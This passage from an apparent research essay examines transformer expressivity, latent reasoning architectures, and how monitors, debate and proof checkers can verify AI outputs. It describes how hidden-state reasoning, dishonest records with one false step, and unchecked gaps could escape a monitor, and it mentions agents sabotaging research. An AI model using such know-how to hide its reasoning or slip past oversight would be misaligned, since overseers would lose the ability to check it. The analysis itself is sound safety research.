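S_t = Σ_j (A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{j+1}) B_j.

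The only difficult part is the product of matrices. In S4 the matrix never changes, so the product is a power of one fixed matrix, which a TC0 circuit can compute. In Mamba the matrices vary but are diagonal, so each one multiplies every entry of the state by its own number. The product then needs only ordinary multiplication, which TC0 circuits can also do. The order of moves matters for the cups, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither design can track five cups over lists of every length with a fixed number of layers.

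Merrill and colleagues also trained several model designs on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. One task was tracking even rearrangements of five objects, which is as hard as tracking the cups. The other two, addition modulo 60 and a task where the order of the moves matters, are in TC0. For each list length, they looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy.

A recurrent network with nonlinear updates needed just one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists in both tasks where order matters, including the one in TC0. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer, so their hidden state helped somewhat in practice.

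### Recurrent designs that can track the cups

Merrill and colleagues found two ways to extend a model beyond TC0. A designer can apply a nonlinear function at each update, or let the input choose a matrix that isn't diagonal. A single layer with either change can recognise any regular language.

DeltaNet, a later design, takes the second route with matrices that are cheap to compute:

A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ.

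Here I is the identity matrix, and k_t is a vector of length one. The update multiplies the part of the state that points along k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves the rest alone. It erases that part when β_t is 1 and reverses its sign when β_t is 2. With β_t = 2 and k_t = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, the update swaps the first two entries of a list of five, which is the move S from the cup example. The move R, which takes the first cup to the end, equals four swaps in a row. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes DeltaProduct, which applies several such updates per token.

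The original DeltaNet kept β_t between 0 and 1, so it could shrink part of the state but not reverse it. Siems and colleagues credit Grazzi and colleagues with showing that a range of 0 to 2 makes parity and permutation tracking possible. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Gated DeltaNet, a version that can also forget, can recognise every star-free language even with the smaller range, and every regular language with the larger one.

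In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that every linear recurrent network can solve only problems in a complexity class just above NC1. DeltaNet, one such network, can solve some of the hardest problems in that class. Simulating this extra power takes deeper circuits, about three times as deep as those for a transformer on texts of 64,000 to a million tokens.

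Nonlinear networks can do more, but two of their updates can't, in general, be combined into a single update of the same form. These networks can follow a path through a graph of one-way links, a problem for which the best known circuits have depth (log n)². For texts of the same lengths, those circuits are about 16 to 20 times as deep as circuits for a transformer. Whether shallower ones exist is a long-standing open problem.

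Trained models matched these predictions fairly well. Merrill and colleagues trained networks to follow paths among up to 100 points and tested them on up to 300. All the designs did well at the training sizes, but only the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect on larger ones. When the task was to multiply long lists of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet also did well, while the transformer failed on lists longer than those in training.

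A model with expressive recurrent layers could track five cups through a very long list of swaps without ever writing down their order for a monitor to read, whereas a transformer of fixed depth eventually has to write something down.

### Models trained to think in vectors

Latent reasoning goes further than recurrence within a layer because it feeds results back to the first layer. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2024 with a method called Coconut. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with hidden thoughts. On a logic task that rewards searching ahead, the model reached 97% accuracy, compared with about 78% with a written chain of thought. On the school math word problems in GSM8K, it reached 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning and about 17% for immediate answers. Hidden thoughts added useful computation,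 but they weren't always a good substitute for text.

Looped models repeat a block of layers before they write each token. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, and it scored higher on reasoning benchmarks with more repetitions. The Ouro looped models followed later that year, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion tokens of training data. Their developers reported that they matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters.

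Looping doesn't always give a model more hidden depth than an ordinary one, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. But developers can easily raise the number of loops, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth this way equals years of normal growth. They are more worried about scaled-up "full-bandwidth transformers", a 2026 design that can pass hidden state forward across an entire context window.

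The important difference among diffusion models is whether they can change a token after choosing it. In masked diffusion, each position starts blank and its token is final once filled in. Zhou and colleagues proved that these models stay in TC0 if they fill in small blocks and write only about log n tokens of reasoning. They also proved that models that can rewrite tokens reach NC1, given polynomially many revisions of a few tokens. The comparison therefore limits the amount of text but not the number of steps, and it doesn't show that masked models would stay in TC0 with long chains of reasoning.

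Zhou and colleagues also built a hybrid called LED, which revises a draft several times before committing to any tokens. They fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and compared LED with standard masked diffusion on the same training data. LED's average scores on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks were 11.4 and 7.7 points higher. LED uses more computation per committed token and learns to correct errors in its drafts. Either difference could explain the gain without a change in complexity class.

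### Why text has been hard to replace

A token carries far less information than one of the model's internal vectors, so a model loses information when it reasons in text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post about models that reason in their own internal language, lists this loss as one argument for moving away from text. A model reasoning in hidden states could also keep several possible next steps open, instead of committing to one as it usually does when it writes a token.

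But training on text is much easier to run in parallel. Every token in an existing document is already known, so a transformer can learn to predict all of them at once. Hidden thoughts aren't recorded in the document, and each one depends on the one before, so the computer has to work through them in order. Linear recurrent layers avoid most of this sequential work because their updates can be combined in pairs. A chain of hidden thoughts passes through the whole nonlinear network at every step, so its steps can't easily be combined that way.

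The forum post also suggests that reasoning in natural language may be a strong local optimum, meaning a model would need a lot of extra training before hidden reasoning worked better. Coconut's result on word problems is consistent with that, but it came from a small 2019 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### What has reached leading models

By late 2026, several large open models combined recurrent layers with attention, though openly documented leading models still reasoned in text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 as examples. These models keep some attention layers because a recurrent state has a fixed size, which makes it hard to copy or recall arbitrary details from a long text.

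The cleanest comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 7B, which are largely the same 7-billion-parameter model except that three-quarters of Olmo Hybrid's layers use Gated DeltaNet. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU exam questions after 49% fewer training tokens. After further training for long texts, it scored 85.0 on a test with 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, although part of that gain came from a different way of handling positions. It did slightly worse on some coding and maths tests.

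Recurrent layers also save memory. Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 MiB, however long the text is, while a full attention layer of the usual size would store 512 MiB at 32,000 tokens. So companies have good commercial reasons to adopt recurrent layers even if they have no interest in hidden reasoning.

Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 gain less hidden computational power than they could because, as Merrill and colleagues point out, they leave out the wider range of β that makes general permutation tracking possible. Olmo Hybrid includes it, and other developers could easily add it. *Complex KDA* (2026) describes a more expressive version of Kimi Linear's recurrent layer that performed about as well as the original in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *M²RNN* (2026) proposes a nonlinear recurrent design for language models, which would remove the limit imposed by linear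 recurrence.

Much less is known about closed models, because companies rarely publish their architectures. In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues were still discussing the possibility that AI companies might switch to latent reasoning.

### What laboratories have said

Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several leading laboratories, warned in 2025 that latent reasoning models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures for this reason.

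The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) is the most direct industry statement on this question. In it, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls the harm to monitoring a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning. It advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. That condition fails if a hidden-reasoning model is much cheaper or more capable, and the brief doesn't commit any company to giving up that advantage.

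OpenAI has made a firmer commitment about training. It says it doesn't directly optimise its frontier models' chains of thought. That would help keep written reasoning faithful to the model's actual reasoning, but it doesn't rule out an architecture that needs less writing.

Redwood Research (2026) proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning or communication their architectures allow. This would be useful even without an agreed limit, because outsiders currently can't tell whether a drop in monitorability, such as GPT-6 Astra's, comes from training or from a change in architecture.

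### Can tools make hidden thoughts readable?

People can sometimes interpret hidden vectors. One tool, the logit lens, shows which tokens the model would be most likely to write if it had to produce one from a given vector. Hao and colleagues used a similar check on Coconut with a problem whose answer was 3 × 3 × 60. The first hidden thought gave high probabilities to "180" and "9", the results of two sensible first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3.

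Natural language autoencoders go further by turning a vector into a written description and then trying to rebuild the vector from that description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. But training for accurate rebuilding could produce a code that the decoder can use but people can't read. Sheffield and colleagues therefore don't count text as readable if training has strongly optimised it to encode a model's hidden states.

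Interpretability methods could eventually give monitors as much information as a chain of thought does, or more, but the Frontier Model Forum judged in its January 2026 brief that these methods weren't good enough yet.

Even a good translation of hidden states into text would give a weaker guarantee than a written chain of thought does in a standard transformer. In a standard transformer, a result can return to the first layer only through the tokens, so a monitor can read everything that takes that route, even if it misinterprets some of it. A latent reasoning model continues from the vector itself, so anything the translation omits can still affect what the model does next.

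## What can a monitor built from a transformer verify?

Many monitors are language models themselves, so they have the same single-pass limits as the models they watch. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a monitor that could never do a task may still be able to verify the result if the model's output includes enough of its intermediate steps.

### Checking a thousand moves

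Suppose a model reads 1,000 moves of the five cups, each either S (swap the first two cups) or R (move the first cup to the end), and reports the final order. A monitor that has only the moves and the reported order must solve permutation tracking to check the report, which a single pass can't do on long enough lists if TC0 and NC1 differ. Having an answer to check doesn't make this easier, because there are only 120 possible orders. A constant-depth circuit that could check one order could check all 120 in parallel and output the one that passed.

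Now suppose the model also writes down the order after every move. Call the starting order q₀, the t-th move m_t, the order after that move q_t, and the reported answer c. The monitor should accept if

(q₀ = ABCDE) ∧ ⋀_{t=1}^{1000} (q_t = m_t(q_{t−1})) ∧ (q₁₀₀₀ = c),

where ∧ and ⋀ mean "and". Each test in the middle involves two neighbouring orders and the move between them. If the starting order is right and every test passes, then q₁ is right, so q₂ is right, and so on to the end. A wrong answer must therefore fail at least one test.

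No test needs the result of another, so a circuit can run them all at once. An order takes seven bits to encode and a move takes one, so each test reads 15 bits. There are 240 correct combinations, one for each old order and move. Each test has an AND gate for each combination and an OR gate that fires if any of them matches. A last AND gate combines the thousand tests. Including NOT gates, the circuit has depth four and about 250,000 gates. Doubling the number of moves doubles the size but leaves the depth at four. The circuit needs no gates that count, so this check is in AC0, a class too small to contain parity.

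A transformer can do the same if the record has a convenient layout. When orders and moves alternate, as in ABCDE, S, BACDE, R, ACDEB, each order only has to be compared with the two tokens before it. The check then has a short program in C-RASP, the small language that Huang and colleagues used to predict which tasks transformers learn well enough to handle longer inputs:

```
bad(i)    = position i holds an order (not the first), and the move
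            at i − 1 does not turn the order at i − 2 into it
errors(i) = number of positions up to i where bad is true
Accept if the first order is ABCDE, errors = 0 at the end,
and the last order is the claimed one
```

No such program can track the cups without the record. S is one swap and R amounts to four, so the final order shows whether the number of S moves was odd, and C-RASP can't compute parity. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer trained on short records could learn to check much longer ones, but not to track the cups over similar lengths. If the orders and moves were in two separate lists, the monitor would have to match order 500 with move 500, which is harder for attention than looking back a fixed distance.

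The monitor has to run every test. A dishonest record can contain one wrong step and be correct from there on, so checking ten steps at random in a 1,000-step record would catch it only 1% of the time. The PCP theorem shows that one can encode a proof so that even three randomly chosen bits give some evidence about whether it is valid, but models don't write their reasoning in such a code.

### Records of other computations

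The same method works for any step-by-step computation. Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2013), in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*, sketch the standard argument, which uses a Turing machine. The record lists the machine's whole tape after every step, along with its internal state and the position of its head. A step can change the record only around the head, so the content of cell j after a step depends only on cells j − 1, j and j + 1 before it. If x(t, j) is the content of cell j after t steps, including the state if the head is there, the record is valid when the first row is right, the last row contains the claimed answer, and

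W(x(t, j−1), x(t, j), x(t, j+1), x(t+1, j))

is true for every t and j. W is a fixed table that depends only on the machine's rules. A computation with 1,000 steps on 1,000 cells needs about a million of these tests, but they can all happen at the same time.

Constant-depth circuits can therefore check the full record of any polynomial-time computation. They can also check claims that are much harder to establish. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding an exam timetable without clashes may take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each pair of exams that share a student. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013), in *Small Depth Proof Systems*, note that AC0 circuits can check proofs for every problem in NP. Whether these circuits can verify a claim depends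 mainly on whether someone supplies the right proof.

Full records are long, so a model would normally write something shorter. In the simulation of a Turing machine described earlier, the transformer records only what changed at each step. To check that log, a monitor has to work out what the current cell contained at each step. A constant-depth circuit can do this only if its gates can count.

If a model always chooses its most likely token, a monitor with the same weights can confirm in a single pass that the model wrote a transcript, however long the reasoning is. As it reads the transcript, the monitor computes in parallel the token the model would have chosen at each position, and these predictions can be compared with the actual text. The check only shows that the transcript is genuine, and its content may still be wrong or describe something harmful.

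### What extra resources add

Most monitors can use more than one forward pass. They can write out their reasoning, ask for a certificate (a record or proof that makes the answer easy to check), or question the model they monitor.

| What the monitor has | What it can verify | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the input and the claim | Only claims in TC0 | Can't track the cups on long lists, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
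| Its own chain of thought, of polynomial length | Any claim in P | It may have to redo all the work |
| One pass and a certificate | Any claim in NP | Someone has to find the certificate |
| Random numbers and a model to question | Any claim in PSPACE | The model may need an impractical amount of computation |
| Two models that argue against each other | Any claim in PSPACE | An honest model must be able to find the flaw in a false argument |

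PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The last three rows describe what constant-depth circuits can verify. A transformer with vectors of fixed length may also need a convenient layout, as in the cups example.

A monitor can track the cups in its own chain of thought by writing 1,000 orders, which takes about 1,000 passes. If the model provides its record as a certificate, the monitor needs only one pass, but it then depends on the model's cooperation.

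### Asking questions the model can't prepare for

A monitor can sometimes verify an answer without any record by asking the model about other versions of the same problem. In *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007) used this idea, with techniques from cryptography, to design checkers for the hardest problems in NC1. These checkers provably need less circuit depth than any program that solves the problem.

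One such technique works for the cups. The monitor disguises the list of moves by inserting random rearrangements r₁, r₂ and so on. The first disguised move is "m₁, then r₁", the second is "undo r₁, then m₂, then r₂", and so on. Every inserted rearrangement except the last cancels, so the monitor can recover the true answer by undoing r₁₀₀₀ at the end. Each disguised move combines at most three rearrangements, so the monitor can prepare the whole list in constant depth. The model receives a completely random list of rearrangements.

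The monitor then mixes in trap questions, which it makes in the same way from a list of moves that do nothing. The correct answer to a trap is r₁₀₀₀, so the monitor has it in advance. The model can't distinguish traps from real questions. If it gets at least a quarter of random lists wrong, it has at most a 0.3% chance of passing 20 traps. If it gets fewer wrong, the most common answer to several disguised versions of the real question is very likely to be right. This method works as long as the model answers each question without seeing the others.

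Interactive proofs extend the idea to far more problems. A verifier sends random questions to a prover, which may be dishonest, and accepts only if the answers are consistent with each other. In *Verifying and decoding in constant depth*, Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (2007) reduced the verifier's depth by having it delegate much of its computation to the prover. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) explain in *Delegating Computation* that such a verifier can still recognise everything in PSPACE, even if each of its gates has a bounded number of inputs, which makes it weaker than AC0. The verifier is allowed to exchange a polynomial amount of text with the prover.

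An honest prover for PSPACE may need an astronomical amount of time. *Delegating Computation* gives a more practical protocol for problems that low-depth circuits can solve. The honest prover works in polynomial time, and the verifier's time is roughly proportional to the length of the input. Each run catches a false claim with a probability of at least one half, so 20 runs leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting one. The verifier's work grows with the depth of the original computation, so long chains of dependent steps also make this kind of verification slower.

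These methods need a precise mathematical definition of the problem. There is a known way to disguise a list of moves, for example, but no obvious way to disguise the question of whether a business plan is ethical.

### Setting two models against each other

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method that could also work for questions that depend on human judgement. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

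A debate can shrink a long disagreement to a single step. Suppose Alice states the order of the cups after 1,024 moves, and also the order after 512. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then states the order in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds they disagree about a single move, which the judge can check. A simulation of 2ⁿ steps needs only n rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. If the judge only inspected one model's answer, it could settle only questions in NP.

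The original proposal included one small experiment, in which a weak image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits. The debaters revealed one pixel at a time. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In the halving method, an honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps to know the midpoints. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the cups example, Bob needs ten bits to name a move, and the judge reads 15 bits to check it instead of the whole record of about 8,000 bits.

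The protocols also allow some steps to depend on human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The main theorems about interactive proofs with one prover fail when steps depend on human judgement. People don't always agree, so Alice has to state the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the results with Alice's probability. The sample size doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it can be very large. If small errors in these probabilities can't grow on their way to the final answer, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements. A more careful proof could presumably lower that number.

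In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, a judge can read as few as log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. They also proved that a judge can decide everything debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. A single pass should be enough for such a judge, because c log₂ n bits have only n^c possible sequences of values, and a constant-depth circuit can look up all of them in parallel.

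All of this assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She splits the possible divisors up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that each range contains no divisor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of her 100 statements is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible for both debaters. The paper proposes having the second debater, Bob, estimate how likely each statement is to be true. He could then express doubt about the argument as a whole without finding the false statement.

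Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate to prevent an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have become good at debating, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay about as honest once in use, and the setting must tolerate some mistakes. The theorems about debate bear mostly on whether winning requires honesty. They don't show that training will find the winning strategy, or that a model will behave the same way after training.

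### Where verification breaks down

Gaps in the record make it harder to check. If the model writes down the order only after every tenth move, each test has to cover ten moves, and the table needs 120 × 2¹⁰, or about 123,000, entries, which is still manageable. If the model writes down the order only after every hundredth move, the table would be impossibly large, and the monitor would have to merge the moves in pairs over seven rounds. A deep model can therefore leave gaps that a shallower monitor can't check in a single pass. The monitor can still work through them in its own chain of thought if the record includes the moves.

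A complete record can also be false. The tests on the cups show that the orders follow from the listed moves, but not that anyone made those moves. A monitor needs to get the moves from a source the model can't edit. For an AI agent that runs commands on a computer, the operating system's log is a better source than the agent's own account.

Many important claims can't be verified by checking each step against the one before. A financial report can mislead investors by leaving out a debt even if every calculation in it is correct. A monitor may confirm that an agent copied a set of files correctly without establishing whether the agent had permission to copy them. Someone has to decide what counts as misleading or authorised, and expressivity theory is little help with that.

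*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed models, no filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones if it uses much less computation than the model does.

### Can anyone verify a model's behaviour on every input?

Verifying that a model will never do something, whatever its input, is much harder than checking one answer or one run. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

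The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program would ever print a certain forbidden word. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P, hiding P's output, and then prints the word if P finishes. The tool's output for the new program would then show whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every P.

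Kolaitis and Sengupta report that idealised transformers can simulate any Turing machine if their output length is unlimited, so the theorem applies to them. Real models have a maximum input length and developers can limit the length of their output, so in principle someone could test every input. This is impractical because a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a 128,000-token window has about 10^650,000 possible inputs.

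A more relevant problem is the bounded one of deciding whether any input of at most n tokens makes the model misbehave within a polynomial number of steps. Any such input is a short proof that the model can misbehave, but if there is none, there is probably no short proof of that in general. For example, someone could build a model that misbehaves only when its input is a solution to a difficult puzzle, such as a timetable without clashes for a particular school. Proving that this model is safe would mean proving that the puzzle has no solution. A constant-depth circuit can check a proposed solution, so verifying safety remains hard even for models that answer in a single pass, if their size can grow with the puzzle.

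These results concern methods that must work for every model. They don't prevent a developer from building a particular system that is easy to verify. For example, if a short program deletes every outgoing message to an outside address, the developer can prove that no such message is sent through that program, whatever the model does. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't show that AI agents can never verify one another, though it is a good reason not to expect a general tool that can certify any model as safe.

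### Proofs that an ordinary program can check

A short program, rather than a neural network, can check the record of the cups almost instantly and without mistakes. Mathematicians divide the work in a similar way when they use the proof-checking language Lean. An AI system may need a huge amount of computation to find a proof, but the program that checks it only has to apply fixed rules. That program rejects any invalid step, regardless of whether the AI is honest or how it found the proof.

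The remaining check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) discusses a set of proofs that OpenAI had released and considers a mismatch in meaning a bigger concern than bugs in Lean. He mentions an argument by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen that a Lean formalisation doesn't correspond to the accompanying proof in ordinary language. He also expects people to get better at translating theorems into Lean.

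The same problem would arise if a developer used proofs to control an AI agent. Suppose the agent's program may delete files only in the folder /tmp. A developer might formalise this rule as "every path the program deletes begins with /tmp/". But on many systems the path /tmp/../home/report refers to a file in a different folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level". A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the program obeys the formal rule, even though the program could still delete the report.

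Writing formal statements and proofs can also take a lot of work. Fortnow (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, discusses a proof that relies on the fact that comparing strings bit by bit and combining a few yes-or-no results takes only polynomial time. This step is so obvious that an earlier blog post on the proof didn't mention it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. In one formal approach, just defining the bit-by-bit comparison takes several helper functions and a recursion. This may matter less as AI systems do more of the work. Before Fortnow's post went up, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major result about complexity classes, the kind of result the post had described as hard to formalise.

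### How well do model-based monitors work?

Developers still need language models to monitor behaviour that nobody has defined exactly. In the OpenAI study described earlier, Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor oversaw a stronger model better when the monitor had more computation for reasoning. Extra computation helped more when the monitor could read the stronger model's chain of thought. Asking the stronger model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies also helped.

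These results fit the theory, since a longer chain of thought lets a transformer do more dependent steps. But they are weak evidence for it, because more reasoning also gives a monitor more chances to detect something suspicious or correct its own mistakes, which could help even on tasks that a single pass can do.

Finding the first mistake in a solution is closer to the task of checking the cups. *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested this with 3,400 solutions to maths problems, some of them correct throughout. On a score that combines accuracy on correct and flawed solutions, GPT-4o reached about 62%, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, about 88%. Both models are now far out of date, but the large difference between them suggests that training matters a great deal, since both could write out an analysis before giving a verdict.

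The commercial models that scored at chance on the harder variable-assignment tasks had to compute the final values themselves, so their results don't show how well they would check a complete record. But even a very reliable checker can raise many false alarms on long records. If a monitor wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm on 63% of correct records with 1,000 steps. To keep that rate below 1%, it would have to wrongly reject fewer than about one correct step in 100,000.

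If a monitor fails to check a complete record of the cups, expressivity limits aren't the cause, because circuits of depth four can check a record of any length. If the monitor has only the moves and the final order, these limits could cause a failure in a single pass, but not if the monitor has enough room to write out the order after each move. Most failures to check maths solutions probably have other causes too, since each step is short and the monitor can reason about it in writing.

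Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a monitor the same lists of moves with an order written after every move, every tenth move, every hundredth move, or only at the end. The monitor would have to answer in a single pass. If accuracy fell as the lists got longer even with an order written after every move, the monitor would be unreliable at a task it has the capacity to do. If accuracy fell mainly as the gaps between written orders widened, a lack of depth would be a more likely cause, and a deeper monitor or one that writes out the missing orders should do better.

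## Can expressivity limits tell us which dangerous capabilities are out of reach?

There seems to be no theorem showing that transformers cannot plan a cyberattack. Such a theorem would make it unnecessary to test new models for that ability. Researchers have several times used the limits of transformers to predict what AI will be unable to do, and their predictions have a poor record.

### Errors that pile up

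*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a task of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it almost perfect at the sizes it had seen, but it failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included written-out steps.

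The paper explains this with a simple model of errors. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε and, once it has gone wrong, returns to the right value at each later step with probability at most c. The chance s_n that it is right after n steps then satisfies

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) s_{n−1} + c.

If c is zero, s_n is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this upper bound is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks, and suggested using them where only a few steps depend on one another.

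Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can express all of the paper's tasks, so this bound isn't an expressivity limit. It applies to any unreliable process, including a person working by hand, and it depends on the values of ε and c. As n grows, it approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues take c to be much smaller than ε, because a model that continues from a wrong number will rarely reach the right answer by luck. But a model that checks its work can have a larger c. If it makes errors at 0.1% of steps and has a 10% chance of repairing a mistake at each later step, the bound allows it to be right about 99% of the time, however long the task is.

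### Eight disks and a million moves

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These two models had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

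Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell almost to zero. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The Apple researchers suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection, about the River Crossing puzzle, was clearly right. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own is present. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot all cross, so the models had lost marks on puzzles that have no solution.

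Lawsen's objection about token limits was weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough to list the solution for 12 disks but not 13. But the models failed at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's paper put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step. The corrected version argues instead that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

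In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of tokens. They also failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) partly supported both sides. Even when asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But the length of a solution was a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. Gemini reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, yet had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because so few sequences of moves work.

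Expressivity theory gives no reason to expect a collapse at eight disks, because each move is easy to work out. In the shortest solution, which disk moves at step t depends only on how many times 2 divides t. For example, 2 divides 40 three times, so the fourth-smallest disk moves at step 40. A model that lists every move for n disks does have to write 2ⁿ − 1 of them, but that is clear without the theory.

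A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used small models without extended reasoning. Each call to a model produced a single move, and the system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw out responses with signs of confusion, such as bad formatting. If each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, the winning answer is right with probability

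1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, voting cuts the error rate per move, ε, from one in a hundred to about one in 96 million. Dziri and colleagues' formula still holds, but with this smaller ε the system has about a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle if its errors are independent. Without voting, its chance would be around 10^(−4577).

Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance how to divide the task into single moves, so their result shows that a system built from language models can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can devise one.

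### A fixed cost per response

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue more directly from complexity theory. A transformer that reads N tokens, with vectors of length d, performs about N²·d operations whatever the tokens are. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, for instance, performed about 109 billion operations on any input of 17 tokens. Their theorem is that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". Sikka and Sikka also apply this to AI agents, including those that check other agents' work.

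The main reason a limit on a single pass doesn't show that a capability is out of reach is that a model can run more than once. Each token it writes takes another pass, so a long chain of thought can involve far more computation than a single pass, just as a processor can run long programs using very simple instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomially many written steps, transformers can solve every problem in P, which includes every problem solvable in n³ steps on an input of length n.

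Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra tokens reasoning models generate help, partly because each forward pass is still limited and partly because token budgets are too small for many tasks. The point about budgets is reasonable, but it means that a developer can raise the claimed limit by paying for more tokens.

Their examples have problems as well:

- **Counting strings.** They argue that a model can't work out how many strings of length k one can make from n tokens, because listing them all takes too long. But the answer is just n^k.
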